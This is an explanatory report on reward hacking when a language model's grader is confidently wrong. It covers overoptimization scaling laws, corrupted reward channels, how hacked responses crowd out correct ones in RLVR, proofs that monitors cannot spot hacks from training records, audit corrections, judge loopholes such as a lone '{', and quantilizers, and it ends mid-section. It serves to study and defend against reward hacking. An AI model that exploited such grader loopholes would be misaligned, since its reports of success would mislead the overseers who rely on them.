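# How a policy should act when its reward signal is confidently wrong

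## What it means for a grader to be confidently wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program produces an output, a *grader* rates it with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes highly rated outputs more likely. Developers apply this method to language models that have already learned to write from large amounts of text, partly because rating an answer is easier than writing a perfect one. The program being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The grader can be a second neural network (a reward model), a language model acting as a judge, or an automatic verifier such as a test suite that runs the policy's code.

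In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a reward model trained on human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit the reward model so that the gap between the two scores predicts the choice. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. If A scores 2 points higher, that probability is about 88%. The developers then train the policy to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, the trusted model from which this stage started. Without the penalty, the policy may drift toward responses that the reward model scores unreliably.

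The score is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, the value a response has for the designers' purpose, which people usually can't observe directly. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the everyday examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests, which stands in for working code. Even graders that look objective are proxies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail.

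The *overstatement* of a response is its proxy reward minus its true reward. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls or stays flat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) starts from the general form of this problem, an adage known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

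### A grader that is right 99.9% of the time

One small example will serve for comparing all the rules that follow. For some prompt, the reference policy produces three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Faulty | 0.1% | −10 | 5 | 15 |

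The grader gives every score an error margin of ±0.1. Sampling from the reference policy earns an average true reward of about 0.43 (0.2 × 1 + 0.799 × 0.3 − 0.001 × 10). A pure maximizer, which always picks the highest-scoring response, gives a faulty answer every time and earns −10.

This grader is excellent by the standard measure for reward models, ranking accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. It correctly ranks 99.4% of answer pairs that come from the reference policy and differ in quality.

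Its confidence looks fine too. A grader is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When its scores imply an 88% chance that people prefer A, people should prefer A in about 88% of such cases, and its error bars should contain the true value at the stated rate. Here the ±0.1 interval contains the true reward for 999 answers in 1,000, so anyone checking it on ordinary samples would conclude that it was, if anything, too wide.

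Calibration also affects the policy's behaviour less than one might expect. Gao and colleagues recalibrated their reward models by rescaling the scores until the implied probabilities fitted a validation set. They noted that this had no effect on best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The rescaling made no difference there because it does not change which response scores highest.

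The example's grader is worse than two other kinds. A *noisy* grader gives scores that scatter around the true reward without a pattern. If the scatter is about a tenth of a point, it can never lift an answer worth −10 above one worth 1. A second kind of grader is badly wrong, but its scores come with a wide error range. Suppose the faulty answers still scored 5, but with an error of ±15. The interval would reach down to −10, and a cautious rule could take that low value into account.

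The grader in the table is *confidently wrong*: it overstates a response by far more than its stated or estimated uncertainty allows. Its overstatement of 15 is 150 times the stated error. Even the bottom of the interval, 4.9, beats every honest score on the table, so a rule that reads the interval picks the same answer as a rule that ignores it. (Whether anyone could detect the fault from scores alone is a separate matter, and the next section takes it up.)

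### Where the error comes from

A grader can arrive at that score of 5 by two routes, and some remedies reach only one of them.

*Extrapolation error* arises where the grader had little data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length well past the point where it helps. Training the policy makes this worse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the policy keeps changing while the reward model usually stays fixed, so the responses it scores look less and less like the ones it was trained on.

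*Labelling error* is error that the grader learns from wrong labels or wrong tests. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it, because the people watching approved of what they saw. A reward model that reproduced their judgments perfectly would still be wrong, even in the middle of its training data, where there is strong statistical reason for high confidence. A test suite that omits a case has the same problem.

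More labels for the new kind of response will reduce an extrapolation error, and a method that measures how unfamiliar a response is may detect one. Neither helps much against a labelling error. More labels from the same annotators reinforce the mistake, and several reward models trained on those labels are likely to share it.

Random mislabelling is much less serious than this. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on comparisons with 33.6% of the labels flipped. The relation they had found between the amount of data and the achievable true reward still held, with a slightly looser fit. But these flips followed the Bradley–Terry model, so they fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality and did not favour any particular kind of response. They could therefore average out, unlike mistakes that all point the same way.

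The table is compatible with either source.

### Why optimization finds the overstated responses

Under the reference policy, the grader overstates reward by an average of 0.001 × 15 = 0.015, which is well within its stated error, so it is accurate on average. One might therefore expect a policy trained on it to earn a true reward only slightly below the grader's score.

This average applies only to the reference policy. The average for a new policy is the sum, over all responses, of each response's overstatement times its probability under the reference policy times its *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more often the new policy gives that response than the reference policy does. The pure maximizer gives faulty answers 1,000 times as often as the reference policy and never gives the other answers, so its average overstatement is 0.001 × 1,000 × 15 = 15. The average rose without any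 change in the grader, because optimization moved probability toward high-scoring responses, and overstatement is one way a response can get a high score.

Some of this happens even when the error is pure noise. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the score is the true reward plus an independent error, both following normal distributions. If the error averages zero, then among responses with a given score

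expected true reward = average true reward + (score − average score) × V/(V + N),

where V is the variance of the true reward and N the variance of the noise. With equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. Luck supplied the other 2. The noise has mean zero over all responses, but it does not have mean zero over the winners.

In this model, though, selecting harder for a high score always raises the expected true reward, just by less than the score rises. If a policy gets worse as its score rises, the cause must be either noise with a less well-behaved distribution (discussed in the section on KL penalties) or a systematic fault in the grader.

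### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues did find that policies got worse. Measuring true reward with human judges would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the judges. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the scores from both the proxies and the 6-billion-parameter model.

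The true reward rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. The curves fitted simple formulas. Write d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the initial one (the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taken under the new policy), and set the initial policy's reward to zero. Then

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

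with α and β depending on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n this is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the policy is back where it began, with everything beyond that a loss. The authors chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held, so it was a prediction and not just a fit.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets α as reflecting mostly noise and β as reflecting mostly extrapolation error, which is consistent with its finding that β shrank smoothly as the reward models grew. The curve excludes labelling error because the labels came from the same model that defined the true reward, and the paper names this as its main limitation. True reward in a real training run could start falling earlier than the formula suggests, or the run could look fine on every measure that shares the labellers' mistake.

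The 2022 experiment left open how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues repeated it on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-n selection could reach at any n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (it explained 99.0% of the variance, against 99.2% for the square-root form), so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. Taken at face value, the square-root law implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the highest reachable reward by about 40%, which makes collecting more comparisons a poor way to make hard optimization safe.

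### A reward for goblins

Clear cases are hard to find outside the laboratory because the true rewards are not available to compare with a real grader's scores. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case in unusual detail. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company eventually traced the increase to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

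Mentions of goblins and gremlins grew because of a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. When OpenAI staff compared answers to the same problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the signal tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Developers had applied the signal only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without it. Model outputs containing the words had also entered the data for later fine-tuning. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun.

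Each overstatement here was presumably tiny, and a single goblin did no harm. The damage came from consistency, because training can amplify an error that always leans the same way. OpenAI does not report what confidence, if any, came with the signal, so the case is clearer evidence of a systematic fault than of false certainty. Huang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a reward model had inadvertently learned to score apologies highly. Training pushed the policy to raise its score by apologizing, until the run collapsed.

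### Errors that do no harm

It would be a mistake to conclude that every wrong score is dangerous. Shang and colleagues analyse policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that does most reinforcement learning on language models, and sort errors by their effect on the growth of true reward. Their central quantity is easy to state. In the simplest version of their model, training raises a response's logit (the number from which the policy computes its probability) at a rate equal to

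current probability × (score − the policy's current average score).

Two kinds of error are therefore harmless. A response scored below the policy's starting average will generally not gain probability, so the size of the error in its score matters little unless the response is really one of the best. In the running example, scoring ordinary answers at 0 instead of 0.3 would be an error three times the stated margin, but it would not mislead the policy. Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect, because that effect is multiplied by the response's small probability.

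Some grader errors help the policy learn. When a mediocre response is much more common than the best one, its logit grows faster, so the policy concentrates on it and progress stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. A grader that wrongly gives the mediocre response a very low score prevents this stall. Conversely, a grader that gives a middling score to a bad but common response can keep the policy there, even though the best response still scores higher. This harm is less obvious than reward hacking. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when training a small Qwen model to satisfy two instructions at once. With half credit for each instruction, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, while with all-or-nothing credit it could learn both.

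The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also used the theory to build a version of ranking accuracy that doesn't count harmless mistakes. It usually predicted the outcome of training better than the ordinary version, but in their main experiments the correlation stayed below 0.4, so the theory is still far from identifying in advance which errors are harmless for a real model.

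The faulty answer in the running example falls between the categories, because it is improbable and its score is far too high. If each kind of answer is treated as a single response, the formula gives an initial pull of 0.2 × (1 − 0.44), or about 0.11, toward good answers and 0.001 × (5 − 0.44), or about 0.005, toward faulty ones. Early training therefore favours the good answers by a factor of more than twenty. But the guarantee for improbable responses weakens exponentially with training time, and it doesn't help a pure maximizer, which ignores how rare a response is.

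## What the grader's scores cannot reveal, and what audits add

Without its true-reward column, the table in the running example shows three kinds of answer that score 1, 0.3 and 5, each with a margin of ±0.1. The scores would look the same whether the grader overstates the rarest kind by 15 points or is right about all three kinds and the rarest is a brilliant answer worth 5. If the grader is right, the pure maximizer earns 5 and a policy that keeps sampling from the reference policy earns about 0.44, so caution would be a mistake that loses about 4.56 points. Training would run identically in either case, because the training algorithm receives only the scores.

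Several theorems build on this observation. They limit what any rule can guarantee when it works from scores alone.

### The corrupted reward channel

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In that model, an agent moves among states by choosing actions, and each state has a true reward, here between 0 and 1. The paper adds a corruption function that turns each state's true reward into an observed reward, and the agent sees the observed reward but not the true one. The paper gives a real example from a boat-racing game, where an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. It also imagines a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading.

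An agent's failure can be measured by its *regret*, the true reward it misses out on compared with an agent that knows exactly which environment it is in. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the environments that might be the real one. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, a no-free-lunch theorem shows that every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

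The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in one environment, it collects t − G in the other, so its average over the pair is t/2 whatever it does. In at least one of the two, its true reward must fall short of the best possible by at least half the gap between the best and worst possible. In the robot example, the robot can't tell from its observations whether the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is genuine, or the reverse.

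Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since scores that can be wrong in any way carry no information. Some assumption has to connect the true reward to the observed one. They assume that at most k states are corrupt, and that the designers may know certain states to be safe. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. They don't use the natural assumption that the true reward is always within a small distance of the observed one, as an error bar would imply, because all their examples violate it.

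Even then, two natural agents can fail almost completely. One maximizes observed reward. The other, a more careful Bayesian agent, treats observed reward only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward. If n states might be corrupt, and at least two of them can be corrupt in the same environment, there are sets of possible environments in which the worst-case regret of both agents approaches 1 − 1/n per step. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The Bayesian agent fails because, after seeing every state, it settles on the one that looks best given its prior beliefs. The set also contains an environment with the same observations in which that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, so the agent could not have avoided the mistake by reasoning better about what it observed.

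### Feedback that comes from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so observations from other states cannot contradict an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore study *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. For example, while the robot is in the kitchen, it could ask a person how much reward showering should get.

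Suppose that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information, and that at most k states are corrupt. The agent can then learn the whole true reward function in finite time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k different states. With more than 2k observations, at most k are wrong, so the correct ones form a majority. If one state may be corrupt, for example, observations from three states are enough. If a Bayesian agent can learn the true rewards this way, its regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

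Occasional careful evaluations by a supervisor in the laboratory could meet this condition. Written stories could too, because a story can describe any state from any other state. Learning by watching a person act is a borderline case, because the person's actions mostly give information about nearby states, and a sensor fault there can distort all of it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about corruption. That assumption fits a broken sensor, because the robot escapes the fault when it leaves the shower, but not an evaluator who makes the same mistake everywhere. Everitt and colleagues note that such errors probably need different assumptions. The labelling errors in the previous section are of this type, so a majority vote may not correct them.

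(Everitt and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no extra feedback, which is to choose at random among high-scoring states. It belongs with the quantilizers in the next section.)

### When hacks crowd out correct answers

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study the same problem in language model training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier gives a response a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. To isolate the effect of wrong acceptances, they assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Each response is then correct, hacked (it passes but is wrong) or rejected.

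Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts the policy's response, and h the *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is a(1 − h). Training raises a, and h does not appear in the objective at all. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the hacked share rises from 30% to 50%, correctness slips from 42% to 40%, and the reward curve shows only improvement. Correctness falls whenever

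a × (growth rate of h) > (1 − h) × (growth rate of a).

To find out when h grows, Moya and colleagues model training as a gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. For each group of responses, let v be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. It points in the direction that makes the group more likely fastest. The log-odds that an accepted response is a hack, log(h/(1 − h)), then change at the rate

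a(1 − a) × [(v_hack − v_correct) · (v_correct − v_rejected) + h × ‖v_hack − v_correct‖²].

The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. Moya and colleagues call its first term *correctness-to-hack leakage*. Leakage is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. Suppose correct answers differ from rejected ones mainly in having a neater layout, and hacks are neater still. Training would then favour the hacks most. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it works against the hacks.

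The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so if the gradients stay the same, a larger share pushes the policy harder toward hacks. This can create a feedback loop because the policy generates its own training data.

In the simplest case, each group contains one response with its own logit, and the rate reduces to (1 − a) × (probability of the hack − probability of the correct response). The more common accepted response therefore gains on the other. Suppose the grader in the running example were replaced by a verifier that accepts good and faulty answers and rejects ordinary ones. Faulty answers would start at 0.1% and good ones at 20%, so the faulty share of accepted answers would shrink. This isn't guaranteed in a neural network, where an update to one response also changes the probabilities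 of many others.

Moya and colleagues tested the theory in contextual bandits, small decision problems with a single choice per prompt, where they could label every response. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. When the hacked share started at 10%, reward and correctness rose together throughout the run. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

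They then held the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the *rejected* responses, which alters the leakage. Hack bias started at 1.2 in every case. With leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. With −1 it fell later, and with −3 it kept rising. Two runs can start with the same acceptance rate and the same number of hacks but end differently because their rejected responses differ.

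### Two labellings, one training record

Moya and colleagues consider whether a monitor could notice the hacks during training. They give the monitor every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. The verdicts are the only information about correctness in this record.

Their proof compares two training runs that make the same random choices and differ only in which accepted responses are labelled correct or wrong. The policy produces the same first response in both. The verifier doesn't use the hidden labels, so it gives the same verdict, and the training algorithm makes the same update. The same holds at every later step, so the two runs produce identical records, and anything a monitor computes from those records is identical too.

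Three limits follow from this, and the first concerns detection. Every accepted response is correct under one labelling, but some are hacks under another. A monitor that raises an alarm in 90% of runs with hacks would also raise a false alarm in 90% of the matching runs without hacks.

A monitor that knows hacks exist still can't tell from the grader's record which responses they are. If some accepted responses are correct and others are hacks, swapping their labels gives a second labelling that also contains hacks and produces the same record. The monitor's judgment of any accepted response is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its probability of error is 50% or more under at least one of them.

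The last limit matters most for the rules in this report, and it applies even to methods that don't try to identify each hack. Moya and colleagues define *selective control* as lowering the probability of hacks without lowering the probability of correct responses. A method that uses only the training record cannot guarantee selective control under every labelling that fits the verdicts. If two such labellings swap which responses are hacks and which are correct, the same update would have to lower a group's probability under one labelling and not lower it under the other.

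This swap resembles the mirror image in Everitt and colleagues' 2017 proof, where any reward could be false, but it assumes a much better grader. Only the grader's acceptances can be wrong, and the guarantee still fails. The argument also extends to a fixed grader's stated confidence, because the grader computes that number from the prompt and the response, so swapping hidden labels does not change it.

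### Penalties add no information

Regularization, a common defence against reward hacking, adds a penalty to the training objective. The three penalties that Moya and colleagues analyse depend only on the policy, a reference policy and the verifier. Swapping the labels therefore doesn't change them either, so none can guarantee selective control.

The best known is the KL penalty, which subtracts β times K from the reward, where K is the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. If training starts at the reference policy, then in the idealized flow K can never exceed (1 − starting acceptance)/β, and the probability of a hack stays within √(K/2) of its value under the reference policy. This is real protection if the reference policy rarely hacks and the penalty is strong. But the penalty only limits how far the policy moves and doesn't determine whether it moves toward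 hacking or away from it.

Another penalty keeps the relative odds of two accepted responses close to the reference policy's. This can do harm when the policy favours the correct response more strongly than the reference policy does, because the penalty then pulls the policy back toward the incorrect one.

The third penalizes steep reward gradients. In the bandit experiments, training without this penalty increased one group of accepted responses and reduced the other throughout the recorded period. If the growing group is the correct one, that counts as selective control 100% of the time; if it is the hacks, 0%. With the heaviest penalty, the first figure fell to zero and the second rose to just under 25%. Changing the penalty's weight therefore changed which labelling gave the higher figure, and the grader's verdicts cannot show which labelling is true.

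Penalties can still succeed on particular tasks, as Moya and colleagues say. When they do, the success must come from some fact about the task or the reference policy.

### Correcting training with audits

An *audit* determines, independently of the verifier, whether an accepted response is correct. A single audit rules out one of any two swapped labellings, but many others that differ only on unaudited responses remain.

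Audits can be used to update the parameters so that the audited hacks become less likely, but this can also make correct answers less likely because all responses share the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the component of this update along the reward gradient, a method they call *projected audit correction*. The remaining update does not immediately change how fast acceptance grows. Since acceptance is the total probability of correct and hacked responses, any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct responses.

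The correction must still overcome the verifier's pull toward hacks. Let w be the gradient of the probability of a hack, and w′ the part of it that remains after the projection. Hacks decline and correct responses increase if

λ × ‖w′‖² > w · (reward gradient),

where λ is the strength of the correction. If w lies entirely along the reward gradient, w′ is zero and no λ is large enough.

A further result bounds the hacked share over a whole stretch of training. If the correction keeps a minimum strength c throughout, and the verifier's pressure toward hacks never exceeds D, the share at time t is at most

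e^(−ct) × (starting share) + (D/4c) × (1 − e^(−ct)).

The initial share of hacks decays exponentially, but continued pressure to hack may leave a remainder. A stronger correction makes this remainder smaller. The theorem assumes that audits are exact and cover every hack the policy produces. If audits are random, dividing each detected hack's contribution by its chance of being audited makes the estimated correction right on average, but the estimate is noisy when audits are rare.

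Moya and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits using a table of rules, and the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and wrong digits before it, so copying the hint was a hack. After fine-tuning the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, they trained it for 20 rounds with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average.

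| After training | Accepted | Correct | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for full auditing. The projection mattered less than the theory might suggest. With full auditing, the plain correction reached 98.4% correctness, slightly more than the projected version. The projection did help early on, with correctness after five rounds at 85%, compared with 66% without it.

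These results are striking for so few labels, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers had planted a single, obvious hack that was common from the start. But in the running example, only about 0.5% of the answers that a verifier would accept from the reference policy are faulty, so 72 random audits would have about a 30% chance of including even one. A single audit of an answer that scores 5 would expose the fault, which is a good reason to aim audits at the responses that optimization is about to favour. Audits also have to be accurate. Auditors who share the annotators' mistaken beliefs would confirm the hacks, and the theory doesn't cover such systematic errors.

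### Auditing the judge before training

Developers can also look for faults in the grader before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) treats a verifier as ordinary software and stress-tests it, comparing a buggy version with a strict one on mathematical answers, structured tool calls and small programming tasks. The faults include accepting the first number in a response and treating printed text as proof that a program works. Such a test can show that a fault exists, but not whether training will amplify it.

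Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made that prediction for language models acting as judges of mathematical answers. Some of these judges mark a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the first loophole to take over would be the one with the highest *exposure*:

exposure = (how often the starting policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it).

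Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted 14 exploit patterns on 471 problems, and sampled 4,000 responses from the starting policy to see how often the patterns occurred. Multiplying these two rates by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. The unmodified policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers mixed the patterns into its fine-tuning data at different rates. This let them vary how often a pattern appeared without changing how often a judge accepted it.

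They ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. A loophole took over in 12 of them, and in all 12 the first loophole to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right loophole in 6 runs, and the policy's rate alone in 2. In six more runs they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the two simpler predictors. Exposure predicted the right pattern every time, and each takeover began within the period they had recorded beforehand. When they blocked one pattern by rule to imitate a patch, their advance predictions were right in three of four runs.

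A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether a loophole would take over. One judge scored 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, yet a loophole took over in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from scored 93.3%, and a loophole took over in only one of three. Loopholes took over in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems that began with planted patterns, and in none of the 12 on easy problems. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group, and GRPO then reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly.

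In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step took over. With the same 256 responses per step, the faulty answer in the running example would have an exposure of about 0.26, which fits the slow start calculated in the previous section. The comparison is loose because the judges in those runs gave an exploit no more reward than a correct answer, while the example's grader gives it five times as much.

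Exposure predicts only the first takeover. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first one. The method also covers only listed patterns, and a larger policy may produce exploits that nobody thought to list.

### Knowledge in place of audits

Moya and colleagues' theorems rule out guarantees that hold under *every* labelling consistent with the verdicts, but they don't imply that every monitor fails on every task. Knowledge about the task can exclude labellings just as an audit can. Lyu and colleagues knew without an audit that "{" doesn't solve a mathematics problem. A programmer who knows that sorting a list never changes its length can reject some programs that pass an incomplete test suite. A monitor that reads the policy's responses can also exclude labellings if it has independent knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. Everitt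 and colleagues' limit on the number of corrupt states is also knowledge of this kind.

Excluding the troublesome labellings removes the obstacle to a guarantee, but the guarantee also requires a training update that reduces hacks without reducing correct answers, and such an update may not exist.

In the running example, suppose a policy must choose between an answer known to be worth 1 and one that scores 5 but may be worth −10. The high-scoring answer is the better choice only if the probability that its score is genuine exceeds 11/15, or about 73%. The score of 5 and its ±0.1 margin cannot change that probability, because both are equally likely whether or not the score is genuine.

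## Quantilizers: sampling from the better part of a trusted distribution

The reference policy in the running example gives a faulty answer once in 1,000 tries. A policy that stays close enough to it will also rarely give faulty answers, however highly the grader scores them. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule based on this observation. Her *quantilizer* picks at random from the better part of a trusted distribution of actions. It is an alternative to a maximizer, such as the program in MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, that is told to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

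### The rule and its guarantee

A q-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q and samples from those. With q = 0.1, it gives a random response from the top 10%. The 10% is a share of the reference policy's probability, so a thousand near-copies of one answer count only as much as the policy is likely to produce them. If the cutoff falls among responses with equal scores, the quantilizer includes just enough of them to fill the fraction. With q = 1 it copies the reference policy, and as q shrinks toward 0 it approaches always picking the highest-scoring response the reference policy might produce.

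Write P(y) for the probability of response y under the reference policy and Q(y) for its probability under the quantilizer. The responses above the cutoff have a total probability of q under P, so sampling only from them means dividing each of their probabilities by q. Responses below the cutoff get zero. Therefore

Q(y) ≤ P(y)/q for every response y,

which means that the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/q.

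Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, such as the overstatement of a response or some harm that the grader doesn't measure. Then

average cost under the quantilizer = Σ Q(y)c(y) ≤ Σ P(y)c(y)/q = (average cost under the reference policy)/q.

The average cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the reference policy, and the average cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of the reference policy. These bounds hold even if the designers don't know the cost function.

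Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score under the same restriction. The restriction is that a policy's average cost must be at most 1/q times the reference policy's for *every* non-negative cost function. For each response, one of these functions puts all the cost on that response, so the policy can't choose any response more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. Under these caps, a policy gets the highest expected score by giving the best-scoring response as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the quantilizer. The theorem suits designers who trust the reference policy's average cost but know nothing about which responses the cost falls on. If they know more, another rule may serve them better.

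The quantilizer uses only the order of the scores. The faulty answer could score 1.01 or 5 million, with a margin of error of ±0.1 or ±0.0001, and the quantilizer would give it equally often. A confidently wrong grader therefore does no more damage than a less confident one that ranks the responses the same way.

### Choosing q in the running example

The top 10% of the reference policy's answers consists of the faulty ones (0.1% of all answers) and about half of the good ones (9.9% of all answers). A 0.1-quantilizer therefore gives good answers 99% of the time and faulty answers 1% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89.

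| q | Faulty answers | Average score | Average overstatement | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 0.1% | 0.44 | 0.015 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 1.02 | 0.075 | 0.945 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.04 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.40 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 5 | 15 | −10 |

In every row the average overstatement is exactly 0.015/q, the most the guarantee allows. The grader overstates only the faulty answers, and they rank first, so the quantilizer multiplies their frequency by the full 1/q.

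True reward peaks at a q of about 0.2, where the quantilizer has dropped the ordinary answers but kept nearly all the good ones. Below about 0.019, the quantilizer does worse than the reference policy, although its average score keeps rising as q shrinks. The designers can't locate the peak from the scores alone. They also need to know how much the scores overstate true reward on average under the reference policy. An audit of 1,000 random answers would have a 37% chance of finding no faulty ones, and the auditor might then conclude that a tiny q was safe.

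This protection lowers the policy's reward if the grader is right. If the rarest answer really is worth 5, a 0.1-quantilizer earns 1.04 on average, while a maximizer earns 5.

A quantilizer is also subject to the limit that Moya and colleagues proved. With q = 0.1, it gives good answers about five times as often as the reference policy does, but faulty ones ten times as often. It works in this example only because the reference policy rarely gives faulty answers. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, hacks outnumbered correct answers even before reinforcement learning. A quantilizer that sampled only from the answers the verifier accepted would hack 56% of the time, and a smaller q wouldn't help because those answers all get the same score.

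A quantilizer could be refined to discard the highest-scoring actions too. In a discussion of *Explained simply quantilizers*, a beginner's introduction on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top 10%. In the running example, discarding the top 0.1% and sampling from the next 10% would give only good answers and a true reward of 1. Another participant doubted that this would help much in practice, because they expected the lower band to contain bad actions too. Discarding the top works only if the overstated scores are concentrated there. It would not remove a bad answer that annotators had taught the grader to score at 1, the same as a good answer.

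### When copying or maximizing has the better guarantee

The simple guarantee assumes that the cost is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens when the grader can also score responses too low. Let m be the largest average overstatement that the designers think possible under the reference policy, and let u be the most by which the grader can *understate* any response. Then a quantilizer's true reward is at least

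average score − m/q − u(1 − q)/q.

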